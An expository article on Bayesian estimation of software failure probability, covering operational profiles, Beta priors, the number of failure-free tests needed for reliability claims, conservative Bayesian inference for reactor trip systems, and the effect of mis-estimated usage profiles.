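# Bayesian reliability estimation when usage is uncertain and prior knowledge of machine-learning systems is weak

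## Failure probability, operational profile and prior

The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability that a program runs without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. Bayesian reliability estimation calculates that probability from test results and a prior, which is a probability distribution expressing what an assessor believed about the system before testing. Bayes' theorem combines the two into a new distribution, the posterior, which supports claims such as "it is 95% probable that this system fails on fewer than one use in a thousand".

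In the 1990s researchers applied the method to software that shuts down nuclear reactors, and others have since applied it to web services, image classifiers, automated vehicles and large language models. The arithmetic is short, but it assumes that the assessor knows how people will use the system and has good grounds for the prior. Both assumptions are often doubtful for machine-learning systems.

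### Demands and the operational profile

A demand is one complete input or task on which a system either succeeds or fails. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) defines a demand on a reactor protection system as a set of circumstances, represented by sensor readings, that require the system to shut the reactor down and keep it safe. For an image classifier, a demand is one image, and for a language model, it may be one question or one coding task.

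The description of a demand has to include everything that can affect the outcome. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for European Space Agency suppliers, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) count the program's internal state and the load on the computer as part of the input. If a program chooses its output partly at random, the random numbers can also count as input. With inputs this complete, the same demand always produces the same result, so each demand either always causes a failure or never does. Failure is still described by a probability because nobody knows which demands cause failures or which demands will arrive next.

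The operational profile is the probability distribution over the demands that a system receives in use. Write OP(x) for the probability that the next demand is x, and let I(x) equal 1 if x causes a failure and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is then

pfd = Σ OP(x) × I(x), summed over all possible demands x.

For inputs that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) use this integral for image classifiers in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, and call it the "probability of misclassification per input".

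Later writers usually trace the operational profile to John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, and his 1993 article *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering*. Musa found profiles practical for ordinary industrial software. According to Strigini and Littlewood, he put the average effort at about two person-months for a project with ten developers, 100,000 lines of code and an 18-month schedule. On one AT&T telephone system, 20% of the operations accounted for 90% of the use, so even a rough profile can direct testing to the most-used operations.

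Engineers seldom list every demand with its probability. For the reactor system that Littlewood and Wright discuss, engineers built the profile in two stages. They specified a distribution over scenarios, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, and then a distribution over details within each scenario, such as the size and location of the break. The details must be consistent with each other. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a program that takes data about hospital patients as input, where 45% of patients are male and 10% are pregnant. A test generator that draws sex and pregnancy independently will make 4.5% of its test patients pregnant men.

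### Why users of the same software see different reliability

The software determines the indicator I(x), and the people and surroundings that supply its inputs determine OP(x), so a change of users can change the pfd even if the code stays the same.

Musa (1999) illustrates a profile with a telephone system in which fax calls have probability 0.15, and voice calls and other operations make up the rest. If the software mishandled one fax call in 100 and handled everything else correctly, its pfd would be 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.0015. In an office where 90% of the calls are faxes, the same program would have a pfd of 0.009, six times as high, and in a household without a fax machine it would never fail.

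This calculation uses a shortcut that recurs throughout the subject. It divides the input space into parts that do not overlap (a partition, whose parts are cells), finds the failure probability within each cell, and averages:

pfd = Σ (probability of cell i) × (pfd within cell i).

Strigini and Littlewood recommend the same weighted average for systems with distinct modes of operation, such as a spacecraft's launch, orbit and landing. If the failure probability within each mode stays the same, an assessor can compute the pfd for a new customer by changing the weights, without new tests. But the failure probability within a mode can change, because two customers may use the same mode in different ways.

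Testing against an average user can work for a manufacturer who pays for every failure across a thousand installations. It does not work for a regulator who licenses one particular plant, because little can be inferred about that plant from the average. For word processors and spreadsheets, there may also be no person who resembles the average user.

### Updating a prior with test results

To learn the pfd from tests, the assessor draws n demands at random from the operational profile, runs them and counts the failures, r. The standard model treats the demands as independent trials with the same failure probability p, like tosses of a biased coin. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli process. The probability of r failures in n tests is then proportional to

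p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r).

A convenient family of priors for p is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), where the assessor picks the positive numbers a and b to match prior belief. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the probability of the test results. The two expressions have the same shape, so the exponents simply add, and the posterior is another Beta distribution:

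Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

The update adds the number of failures to a and the number of successes to b, so the posterior mean of the pfd is (a + r) / (a + b + n).

The independence assumption suits some systems better than others. Littlewood and Wright find it reasonable for a reactor, where demands are far apart and the system restarts between them. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) accept it for a language model that starts every task in a fresh session, but reject it for long conversations and for agents whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

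Assuming that tests are independent can matter a great deal. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, analyse a model in which one outcome can influence the next. In the extreme case, every test has the same outcome as the first. If the failure probability is p, the chance of passing n tests in a row is then 1 − p for any n, so ten thousand passed tests provide no more evidence than one.

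### How many failure-free tests a claim requires

For safety-critical software, the interesting case is usually r = 0, because a regulator will not license a program with a known fault. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell et al., 1992) introduced formulas for this case that combine random test results with information about the input distribution and prior assumptions about the pfd.

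The simplest version starts from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which spreads belief evenly over all values of p between 0 and 1. After n tests without failure the posterior is Beta(1, n + 1), and the probability that the pfd lies below some bound p₀ is

1 − (1 − p₀)^(n + 1).

For 95% confidence in a pfd below 0.001, the term (0.999)^(n + 1) has to fall to 0.05 or less, which first happens at n = 2,994. For a bound of 0.0001 the answer is 29,955. The same formula gives the other entries here:

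| Claim | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| pfd below 0.01 | 298 | 458 |
| pfd below 0.001 | 2,994 | 4,602 |
| pfd below 0.0001 | 29,955 | 46,049 |

The number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the bound on the failure probability. Each further factor of ten in reliability requires ten times as many tests, which is the basic reason testing alone cannot establish very small failure probabilities.

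A failure increases the amount of testing needed to support the claim but does not rule the claim out. For 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.001, Littlewood and Wright calculate that one failure raises the required total from 4,602 demands to 6,635, and two failures raise it to 8,402. They assume that repairing the fault leaves the pfd unchanged, which gives no credit for a good repair but also ignores the possibility that the repair introduces a worse fault.

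Classical statistics, which uses no prior, requires 4,603 failure-free tests instead of 4,602, but its 99% means something different. The Bayesian 99% is the probability, given the prior and the tests, that the pfd is below the bound. The classical 99% describes the test procedure. If the pfd were above the bound, software would pass this many tests at most 1% of the time.

### Surviving the next M demands

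An operator is likely to want to know whether the system will get through next year without failing, which a bound on the pfd does not directly show. If the pfd were known to be p, the probability of no failures in M further demands would be (1 − p)^M. Since the pfd is uncertain, the Bayesian estimate of this probability is the posterior mean of (1 − pfd)^M.

Two assessors can agree on a bound for the probability of failure on demand (pfd) and still disagree widely about survival. For example, both might be 99% sure the pfd is below 0.001 and give the remaining 1% to a pfd of 0.01. If one puts the 99% on a pfd of exactly zero and the other puts it on 0.0009, the first gives the system a 0.99 probability of surviving the next 1,000 demands, and the second gives it 0.40.

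With a uniform prior and n failure-free tests, the mean works out to a simple fraction:

probability of surviving the next M demands = (n + 1) / (n + M + 1).

With this prior, a system that has passed 4,602 tests without failure has a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands and an 82% chance of surviving the next 1,000. After any long run of n failure-free tests, the chance of surviving another n demands is almost exactly one half. To be 95% sure of surviving 1,000 demands, the assessor needs 18,999 failure-free tests, or about nineteen for every future demand.

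Littlewood and Wright argue that safety-critical requirements should specify the probability of surviving a given number of future demands, partly because of how much more testing is then needed after a failure. Suppose a system fails on the last of its 4,602 tests. To show with 99% confidence that its probability of failure on demand is below 0.001, it needs only 2,033 more failure-free demands. To show about a 99% probability of surviving the next 46 demands, it needs 4,627, slightly more than in the first test. Littlewood and Wright prove that when a survival requirement covers more than one demand, a failed test must always be followed by a longer one, which seems appropriate for a reactor.

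### Accuracy is not reliability

Machine-learning developers usually report accuracy, the share of a fixed test set that a model gets right. One minus the accuracy is a fair estimate of the pfd if the test set represents the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues point out that accuracy is a maximum-likelihood estimate (the value of the unknown that makes the observed results most probable) that relies on this assumption.

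Data sets often do not reflect how frequently each kind of input occurs in use. Zhao and colleagues note that developers normally collect balanced training data so that the model performs well on every category, whether or not the categories are equally common in use. Suppose a classifier misreads 2% of the images in one category and none in the other. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its error rate is 1%. In use, its error rate is 1.8% if the harder category makes up 90% of the images and 0.2% if it makes up 10%.

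Even with a perfectly representative test set, the uncertainty in the pfd still has to be calculated. If a model gets all of 1,000 images right, a uniform prior gives 95% confidence that its pfd is below about 0.003, whereas taking the 100% accuracy at face value would mean predicting that it never fails. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make a similar criticism of language-model benchmarks, which describe performance on the questions in the set but not how likely the model is to complete its next hundred tasks without failure.

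### The two unknowns

The operational profile enters the calculation explicitly through the weights OP(x) and implicitly through the update. The expression p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r) applies to the pfd in use only if the test demands come from the operational profile. If they come from another distribution (the test profile), the posterior describes the pfd under that distribution.

The telephone software from the earlier example mishandles one fax call in 100. If only 1% of test calls are faxes, its pfd in testing is 0.0001, and it has a 74% chance of passing all 2,994 tests. If it passes, the testers would report 95% confidence in a pfd below 0.001, but its pfd in the fax-heavy office is 0.009. More tests from the same profile would not reveal the mismatch unless the testers counted faxes separately. Where usage is unknown, assessors can treat the profile as uncertain, for example by using a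 Dirichlet distribution, which expresses belief about a set of probabilities that must sum to one.

The prior density multiplies the likelihood of the test results, and it can strongly affect the conclusion when there are few or no failures. A Beta(1, 1000) prior gives a 63% chance before testing that the pfd is below 0.001. Raising that chance to 95% takes 1,995 failure-free tests, compared with 2,994 under a uniform prior. Priors meant to express ignorance also affect the result. The uniform prior has a mean pfd of one half, which is implausible for a carefully built protection system. Another standard "ignorance" prior, Beta(½, ½), reduces the number of tests to about 1,920. Strigini and Littlewood concede that no prior definitively represents complete ignorance.

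A prior should therefore rest on evidence. Salako and Zhao list formal analysis of the code, the record of similar systems and improvements in how developers build software. Elicitation is meant to turn such evidence into a distribution that expresses only what the assessor knows, but few assessors can justify an entire distribution. Some methods require less. Conservative Bayesian inference takes a few justified statements about the pfd and reports the worst result they allow, while other methods use a set of priors instead of one. Both approaches still need some prior knowledge, which Zhao and colleagues warn is quite hard to obtain for deep-learning models.

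## A protection system that never fails in test

A reactor trip system shuts down a nuclear reactor when temperature, pressure or another measurement leaves its safe range. Engineers call it an on-demand system because it may do nothing for months before it has to act. Regulators expect its software to pass every test, so the only test result that enters a Bayesian estimate is the number of demands passed, n. The rest of the estimate comes from the prior.

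### How much the prior matters when nothing fails

Suppose the trip software passes 1,000 tests. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the posterior mean of the pfd is 1/1,002, or about 0.0010. With Beta(½, ½) it is 0.5/1,001, or about 0.0005. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, yet one estimate is twice the other, and the ratio is still two after a million failure-free tests. Failures would bring the ratio closer to one. After ten failures in 1,000 tests, the two means would be 0.0110 and 0.0105.

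Estimates can differ by more when the priors express real knowledge. Salako and Zhao consider three assessors whose priors, Beta(2, 20000), Beta(1, 10000) and Beta(0.1, 1000), all have a mean pfd of 0.0001. After 10,000 failure-free tests, the posterior means are about 0.000067, 0.000050 and 0.000009, so the largest is about seven times the smallest.

Assessors usually justify a convenient prior family, such as the Beta, by saying that plentiful data will outweigh the prior. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) estimate the risk of catastrophic failure in underwater robots. They argue that the usual justification doesn't hold for safety-critical systems, which hardly ever fail. When one does fail, its engineers redesign it, which makes the old record obsolete.

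### Grounds for a prior in conventional software

Before statistical testing starts, engineers can gather several kinds of evidence about conventional software, including how it was developed. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets four safety integrity levels, each with stricter requirements for developers than the last. For an on-demand system, level 3 corresponds to a pfd below 0.001 and level 4 to a pfd below 0.0001. Salako and Zhao give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the pfd is at most 0.001, partly because the developers had to meet level 3. The assessor has to judge that 90% independently. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) note in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that the standard gives no guidance on how confident anyone should be that a system built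 to a given level has reached it.

This problem came up in the early 1990s, during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The plant's safety case (the documented argument that it is safe enough to operate) first required the software-based protection system to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001 or lower. The evidence included the quality of the development process, tests, and static analysis (examining code without running it). Nuclear experts could not agree that this evidence supported 0.0001 with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 0.001 would be sufficient, partly because the software was backed up by a simpler hardware system, for which a stronger reliability claim could be justified. The regulators accepted the revised figure, and statistical testing after licensing supported it. But nobody had stated how confident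 the assessors were that the software system met the 0.001 figure, or how confident they needed to be.

The record of earlier products might seem to be stronger evidence. *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) treats similar products as a family whose pfds come from the same unknown distribution. Two products count as similar if an assessor who has not seen them run would not expect either to be more reliable than the other, though their actual pfds can differ.

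In the paper's main example, three earlier products have each handled 10 million demands without failure. Under most of the priors that Littlewood and Wright try, a new product then has a probability of about 0.75 of surviving its first 10 million demands. If the assessor knows nothing about the earlier products but has seen this one survive 10 million demands, its probability of surviving another 10 million is above 0.9. The earlier products provide weaker evidence because three is a small sample of a family, however long each has run. Littlewood and Wright conjecture that for very long records the probability approaches (k − 1)/k, where k − 1 is the number of earlier products, all without failures. Even ten earlier products would then give a probability of only 10/11, or about 0.91.

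An assessor may reason that software could be free of faults because it does a simple job, has a simple design and has been formally verified (mathematically proved to meet its specification). The chance that the pfd is exactly zero is called the probability of perfection. Even with a proof, this probability is below one, because the specification may be wrong. Bishop and colleagues expect experts to be more comfortable judging that such software may have no faults than claiming that a complex program certainly has faults but almost never fails.

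### How conservative Bayesian inference works

Most of these grounds are weak or missing for learned models, but for a trip system they can support one or two definite statements. Zhao, Robu and colleagues give the examples of 80% confidence that a catastrophic failure cannot happen and 90% confidence that its probability is below 0.001. Each statement specifies far less than a full prior distribution.

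Bishop and colleagues had seen assessors deal with this by claiming less than they believed. An assessor who was fairly sure the pfd was below 0.0001 would claim only 0.001, then treat that figure as certain in the rest of the safety case. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) began as an attempt to find out whether this reasoning is ever sound.

The assessor first states the partial prior knowledge that the evidence supports. This can be a confidence t that the pfd is at most e, a probability of perfection, a lower bound on the pfd, or a list of probabilities for several ranges. Infinitely many priors are consistent with any such statement. If the assessor is 90% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0001, that 90% of the probability could all lie at zero, all at 0.0001 or anywhere between, and the other 10% anywhere above 0.0001.

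The assessor then chooses the quantity to report, such as the posterior confidence that the pfd meets a target, and searches the set for the prior that gives the worst value. The full prior that the assessor would have written down with unlimited time and self-knowledge is also in the set, so it cannot give a worse value than the one reported.

### The worst case for a target

The search for the worst prior has a short solution for the simplest kind of statement, in which the assessor has confidence t that the pfd is at most e. Suppose the regulator's target is a larger value, p. A system with pfd q passes n independent tests with probability (1 − q)^n, which falls as q rises. The worst prior makes passing as unlikely as possible for systems that meet the target and as likely as possible for systems that miss it.

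The assessor assigns a share t of their belief to failure probabilities between 0 and e. Within that range, a system with failure probability e is the least likely to pass all n tests, so the worst prior puts all of t at e, where it contributes t(1 − e)^n to the probability of passing.

The remaining 1 − t lies above e. Any part of it between e and p would count in favour of the claim, so the worst prior has all of it above p. If it were far above p, the passed tests would nearly eliminate it. It does the most damage immediately above p, where it contributes (1 − t)(1 − p)^n. Bayes' theorem then gives

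posterior confidence that pfd ≤ p is at least t(1 − e)^n / [t(1 − e)^n + (1 − t)(1 − p)^n].

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) review this result, which earlier work had applied to automated vehicles. They call e the engineering goal because developers normally aim for a pfd well below the required pfd.

For an engineering goal of 0.0001 and a target of 0.001, the formula gives these numbers of failure-free tests:

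| Prior confidence that pfd ≤ 0.0001 | Tests for 95% confidence in pfd ≤ 0.001 | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 830 | 2,663 |
| 0.5 | 3,270 | 5,103 |
| 0.1 | 5,710 | 7,543 |

The uniform prior requires 2,994 tests for 95% confidence, whereas an assessor who starts with t = 0.9 needs far fewer even in the worst case. The difference arises because the uniform prior gives good systems very little probability, only 0.0001 for a pfd below 0.0001. CBI is conservative about whatever the assessor leaves unspecified, but it uses t as given. An assessor who starts with t = 0.95 therefore needs no tests for a 95% claim, and the regulator is then relying entirely on that person's judgement.

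The engineering goal must also be stricter than the target. If e equals p, the two powers in the formula cancel and the confidence stays at t after any number of tests. An assessor whose only prior statement is 90% confidence in a pfd below 0.001 therefore cannot use CBI to become more than 90% confident in that bound.

### The next demand, and the chance of perfection

Bishop and colleagues originally developed CBI for the probability that the system fails on its next demand, which equals the mean of the assessor's distribution for the pfd. The worst prior for this quantity is different. Before any tests, it again places the share t at e, but it places the rest at a pfd of 1, where the system always fails. The worst-case probability of failure is then te + (1 − t). To claim 0.001 from this bound, an assessor would need 99.91% confidence that the pfd is below 0.0001, which Bishop and colleagues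 admit is too demanding to be useful.

Passing tests quickly lowers the worst-case probability of failure. A single pass rules out a pfd of 1, so the worst case places the assessor's remaining doubt at a lower pfd. A higher pfd makes the next failure more likely but the passed tests less likely, and the worst-case value balances these two effects. If an assessor is 99% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0005, then after 50 failure-free tests the worst case places the other 1% at a pfd of about 0.02. A system with that pfd has a 36% chance of passing 50 tests. The worst-case probability of failure on the next demand falls from 0.0105 before testing to 0.00057 after 50 tests and 0.000504 after 1,000.

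The conservative estimate of the probability of failure on demand (pfd) can never fall below 0.0005, because the worst prior gives no probability to lower values. Bishop and colleagues think an expert would find this too conservative, since most people would take a very long run of successes as evidence of a very low pfd. They therefore let the assessor state a probability that the software is perfect, with a pfd of exactly zero. Throughout the next table, the assessor has 99% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0005, and the software has passed 1,000 tests. Only the part of that 99% assigned to a pfd of zero changes.

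| Prior probability of perfection | Worst-case probability of failure on the next demand | Posterior probability of perfection under that worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000504 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.000423 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.000189 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.000032 | 0.94 |

A probability of perfection is useful even if the assessor can say nothing else. If it is t, Zhao, Robu and colleagues show that the probability of failure on the next demand after n failure-free tests is at most

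(1 − t) / [t(n + 1)] × [n / (n + 1)]^n.

After 1,000 tests this is 0.00037 for t = 0.5 and 0.00004 for t = 0.9. The uniform prior gave 0.0010 for the same tests, so the worst case can be more favourable than the estimate from a standard prior that doesn't allow for perfect software.

Perfection matters much less when the claim is that the pfd is below a target. If the assessor with t = 0.9 changes the engineering goal from 0.0001 to zero, the number of tests needed for 95% confidence in a pfd below 0.001 falls from 830 to 747. Most of the tests are needed to rule out systems with a pfd just above the target, which are equally hard to rule out with either goal.

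### When the tests may not be independent

All of these results assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao's two papers on correlated tests drop that assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another, alongside the pfd. If this probability equals the pfd, the tests are independent. If it is higher, failures cluster and so do successes. The assessor states how likely positive correlation is, and CBI finds the worst joint prior for the two unknowns.

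In Salako and Zhao's first paper, the three assessors with Beta priors each give a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative correlation, where outcomes tend to alternate. Their confidence in a pfd below 0.0001 at first grows almost as it would under independence, then peaks and declines towards zero as failure-free tests accumulate. Salako and Zhao prove that this happens with any continuous prior for the pfd if the assessor gives positive correlation any nonzero probability. Allowing for negative correlation has no visible effect.

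The two-point argument helps to explain this surprising result. Suppose the assessor with 90% confidence in a pfd below 0.0001 and a target of 0.001 assigns 1 percentage point of the remaining 10% to test outcomes being positively correlated. In the worst case, that 1% belongs to a system with a pfd just above 0.001 whose tests all have the same outcome, so it passes any number of them with probability 0.999. A good system with a pfd of 0.0001 and independent tests has only a 0.7% chance of passing 50,000. The assessor's confidence that the system meets the target rises to about 98% after 4,500 passed tests, then falls to 92% after 20,000, 38% after 50,000 and less than 1% after 100,000.

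The record has become too good to be explained by the software. Salako and Zhao mention that the test demands may have been unusually easy, the test generator may systematically miss the inputs that cause failures, or the test oracle (the mechanism that decides whether each output was correct) may overlook failures. More tests of the same kind cannot rule out any of these explanations, so the assessor has to check the generator and the oracle separately.

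Assigning some prior probability to the software being perfect prevents the collapse, since perfect software also passes any number of tests. If the 90% in the example refers to a pfd of exactly zero, confidence rises towards 98.9% and does not fall back. It does not reach 100%, because tests that never detect anything would also show no failures.

Salako and Zhao's second paper illustrates how sensitive the results are. After 100,000 failure-free tests, an assessor who assumes independence and allows for perfection can claim with 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.000037. An assessor who replaces perfection with an engineering goal of 0.00001 can claim 0.000047. If this second assessor gives positive correlation a probability of 0.0035, the bound rises to 0.1, more than 2,000 times higher.

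The second paper also finds that an assessor can end up more confident after a few failures than after none. A mixture of failures and successes rules out the most damaging hypothesis, that the system's tests all have the same outcome. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only after a great many more successes. This is little help for a trip system, because engineers take it offline after a failure, repair it and start a new series of tests.

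### From a few statements to a full prior

For years, researchers solved CBI problems with a new proof for each combination of reported quantity and statements about the prior. In November 2025, Salako and Muhammad published a more general theorem in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor divides the possible values of the pfd into any number of intervals and states a probability for each. For a given number of successes and failures, the theorem gives the lowest probability of surviving the next m demands and the prior that produces it. That prior puts each interval's probability at a single point, nearly always an endpoint.

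The paper also relates CBI to ordinary Bayesian inference. Suppose an assessor has a particular Beta prior in mind but states only the probabilities it gives to a few intervals. CBI will give a more pessimistic answer than the full Beta prior would. If the assessor divides the intervals ever more finely, so that the widest one shrinks towards zero, CBI's worst-case answer converges to the one from the full prior.

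Knowing only the probabilities a prior gives to a few intervals can greatly increase the number of tests required. Salako and Muhammad take the uniform prior and keep only its probabilities for three ranges of failure probability per demand: up to 0.000001, from there to 0.0001, and above 0.0001. To show a 99% probability of surviving the next 46 demands, the full uniform prior requires 4,602 failure-free tests, while the three probabilities alone require 46,861. Moving the upper dividing point changes the second figure, but it stays above 39,000 in all their examples.

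The uniform prior spreads 99.99% of its probability evenly between 0.0001 and 1, so almost all of it goes to systems that would fail early in testing. The three statements allow all of that 99.99% to be concentrated at a single pfd. After 46,861 tests, the worst case is a pfd of about 0.00024, where a system passes a long series of tests fairly often but still narrowly misses the 99% requirement. About nine-tenths of the testing under CBI therefore replaces an assumption that the uniform prior makes without evidence.

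Failures make the number of statements even more important. If the assessor has divided the range into only two intervals, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability of survival to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it. Salako and Muhammad consider this result appropriate, because two statements are too little evidence to exclude a terrible system once it has failed.

### Are the worst-case priors believable?

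An obvious objection to CBI is that it uses a prior nobody believes. No engineer thinks a trip system's pfd must be either exactly 0.0001 or slightly above 0.001. If the prior is supposed to express an assessor's beliefs, a two-point distribution looks like a strange basis for a licensing decision.

Salako and Muhammad reply that the statements express the assessor's beliefs. The two-point prior is not meant to describe those beliefs, only to show how bad the conclusion could be if the statements are true. Salako and Zhao add that the assessor has no grounds to dismiss this worst prior without further evidence, since it is consistent with everything the assessor has been able to justify.

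This reply works if the assessor has nothing more to say, which is seldom the case. Bishop and colleagues concede that an assessor who gives one point on the distribution would probably also agree that the pfd has some chance of lying anywhere below that point. The assessor can add this knowledge as another statement, and the convergence result guarantees that enough statements will close the gap. But each statement needs its own justification, and Bishop and colleagues warn that experts are very poor at estimating the extreme tails of a distribution.

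Some prior beliefs reduce the required testing much more than others. An assessor with 90% confidence in a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 0.0001 needs 830 failure-free tests to be 95% confident in a pfd below 0.001. If the assessor can add a 50% probability that the pfd is below 0.00001, the requirement only falls to 786 tests. If the assessor can instead add a 5% probability that the pfd is above 0.01, it falls to 213, because systems that bad usually fail within a few hundred demands. For this kind of target, an assessor gains more from evidence about how a poor system would behave than from finer judgements about how good the system might be.

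## Conventional software used differently from how it was tested

Every calculation for the trip system assumed that the test demands came from the operational profile. IEC 61508 lists this as a condition for its own statistical tests, but engineers can rarely be sure they have met it. *Software Reliability Estimation under Uncertainty* (Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram, 2004) describes two difficulties besides the differences between customers. The frequencies of the complex event sequences that activate process-control software are hard to estimate in advance, and new functions change how people use a product.

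Engineers at Bell Labs based their tests of a large industrial system on an operational profile, but the reliability they expected differed from what they measured in beta testing (trial use before full release). *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) attributes the gap to differences in operational profile.

### How an error in the profile becomes an error in the estimate

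Suppose that only the weights of the cells change, so that each cell has the same pfd in testing and in use. Subtracting one weighted average from the other gives the error:

pfd in use − pfd in testing = Σ (operational weight of cell i − test weight of cell i) × (pfd within cell i).

The weights in each profile sum to one, so the differences between them sum to zero. If every cell had the same pfd, these differences would cancel and any profile would give the correct overall pfd. A wrong profile causes error only to the extent that some cells are less reliable than others.

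Two programs each have two cells. The testers ran 90% of the tests in the first cell and 10% in the second, but customers use both cells equally.

| Cell pfds | Pfd under the 90/10 test profile | Pfd under 50/50 use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.05 | 0.0059 | 0.0255 | 0.0196 |
| 0.001 and 0.002 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 0.0004 |

The same mistake about usage makes the first program's pfd more than four times as high as the tests suggested, and the second program's about a third higher.

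The size of a profile error can be expressed as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. It equals the share of demands that would have to move to another cell to turn one profile into the other, here 0.4. The worst outcome is that all of this weight moves from the most reliable cell to the least reliable one, so

size of the error ≤ total variation distance × (highest cell pfd − lowest cell pfd).

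With only two cells the bound is exact. For the first program it gives 0.4 × 0.049 = 0.0196.

An assessor can rarely use this bound directly, because it requires knowing the cell pfds. If nothing is known about them, the spread could be as large as 1, and a shift of 1% of the demands could add 0.01 to the pfd, which is ten times a target of 0.001.

### Why the sensitivity studies disagree

Researchers have tried to measure how much profile errors matter in practice. Early studies used reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the failures that occur while engineers test and repair a program, then extrapolate the curve. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, review this work and find it contradictory.

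According to Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), Musa found in 1994 that the error in the reliability estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the occurrence probabilities in 99.4% of the configurations he studied. In their own paper, *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, they applied several growth models to one software system whose faults they already knew. This let them compare each model's estimates with the real growth in reliability, which they did for various operational profiles. Profile errors did not heavily affect the models' accuracy, although the effect depended on how accurately the system had been tested.

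Chen, Mathur and Rego (1994), however, found in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors* that the error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. They represented simulated programs as random flow graphs, introduced errors into the profile and computed estimates with four growth models, two of which also took account of test coverage. Pietrantuono and colleagues describe this growth as linear, but a companion paper, *Investigating Coverage-Reliability Relationship and Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, by Chen, Garg and colleagues, also reports nonlinear growth. In 2008 Cai and colleagues compared testing techniques under inaccurate profiles and found that the inaccuracy affected the estimates.

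The identity explains part of this disagreement. Suppose an operation makes up 10% of use and has twice the program's average pfd, and the testers give it a weight of 11%. This 10% error in the weight makes their estimate of the overall pfd only 1.1% too high. The error in the estimate exceeds a fifth of the error in the weight only if the operation's pfd is more than 2.8 times the average. If Musa's figures are percentage errors of this kind, they are what we would expect for programs whose failures are spread over many operations. In the first program in the table, where the rarer cell has 8.5 times the average pfd, the same error in its weight changes the estimate by 8.3%.

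The identity may also explain why Pasquini and colleagues found that the quality of testing matters. Thorough testing removes faults, which lowers the cell pfds and usually narrows the gaps between them. This reduces the absolute error but not necessarily the relative error. If repairs cut both cell pfds in the first program to a tenth of their values, the shift in usage would still make the overall pfd more than four times the estimate from testing.

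The identity gives a straight line when the cell pfds are fixed, so it does not explain Chen and colleagues' nonlinear result. In a growth model, the pfds depend on the test profile, because it affects which faults the engineers find and remove. For example, a fault might cause failures on 1% of the demands in a cell that makes up 10% of use. If 10% of the tests fall in that cell, the fault has a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 tests. If 5% of the tests fall there, the chance is 0.7%, and if only 1% do, it is 37%. Between the last two cases, the profile error less than doubles, from 5 to 9 percentage points, but the expected number of failures from this fault rises 55-fold.

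This may cause the nonlinearity, but checking it would require the pfd of every cell before and after testing. Pietrantuono and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the reliability models and programs that each study used.

### Discarding tests, adding tests and changing the weights

An assessor who learns that the profile was wrong can still use the earlier tests. Miller and colleagues proposed three adjustments: discarding tests until the rest match the new profile, running more tests until the full set matches it, or keeping the existing tests and changing the weights in the estimate.

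Suppose a program has passed 3,000 tests, 2,700 in cell A and 300 in cell B, but customers turn out to use both cells equally. The assessor can match this profile by discarding tests, keeping all 300 from B and a random 300 from A. With a uniform prior, the 95% bound on the pfd then rises from 0.0010 to 0.0050.

To get back to 0.0010 by adding tests, the assessor needs 1,500 in each cell, which means running another 1,200 in B, because the surplus tests in A do not help.

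Changing the weights requires a separate estimate for each cell. With a uniform prior for each, the posterior mean pfds are 1/2,702 for A and 1/302 for B. The overall mean is 0.00066 with the test weights and 0.0018 with the new ones. The new estimate still uses every test, but it depends mostly on the 300 tests in cell B, which now contributes nine-tenths of the estimated pfd.

Dividing the program into cells also changed the prior. A single uniform prior for the whole program would have given a mean of 0.00033 after 3,000 tests, half the mean from two separate priors with the same weights. An assessor who uses this adjustment therefore has to justify a prior for each cell.

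### A bound that allows for the least-tested cell

Miller and colleagues did not formally justify discarding tests. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) provides a formal justification for classical confidence bounds.

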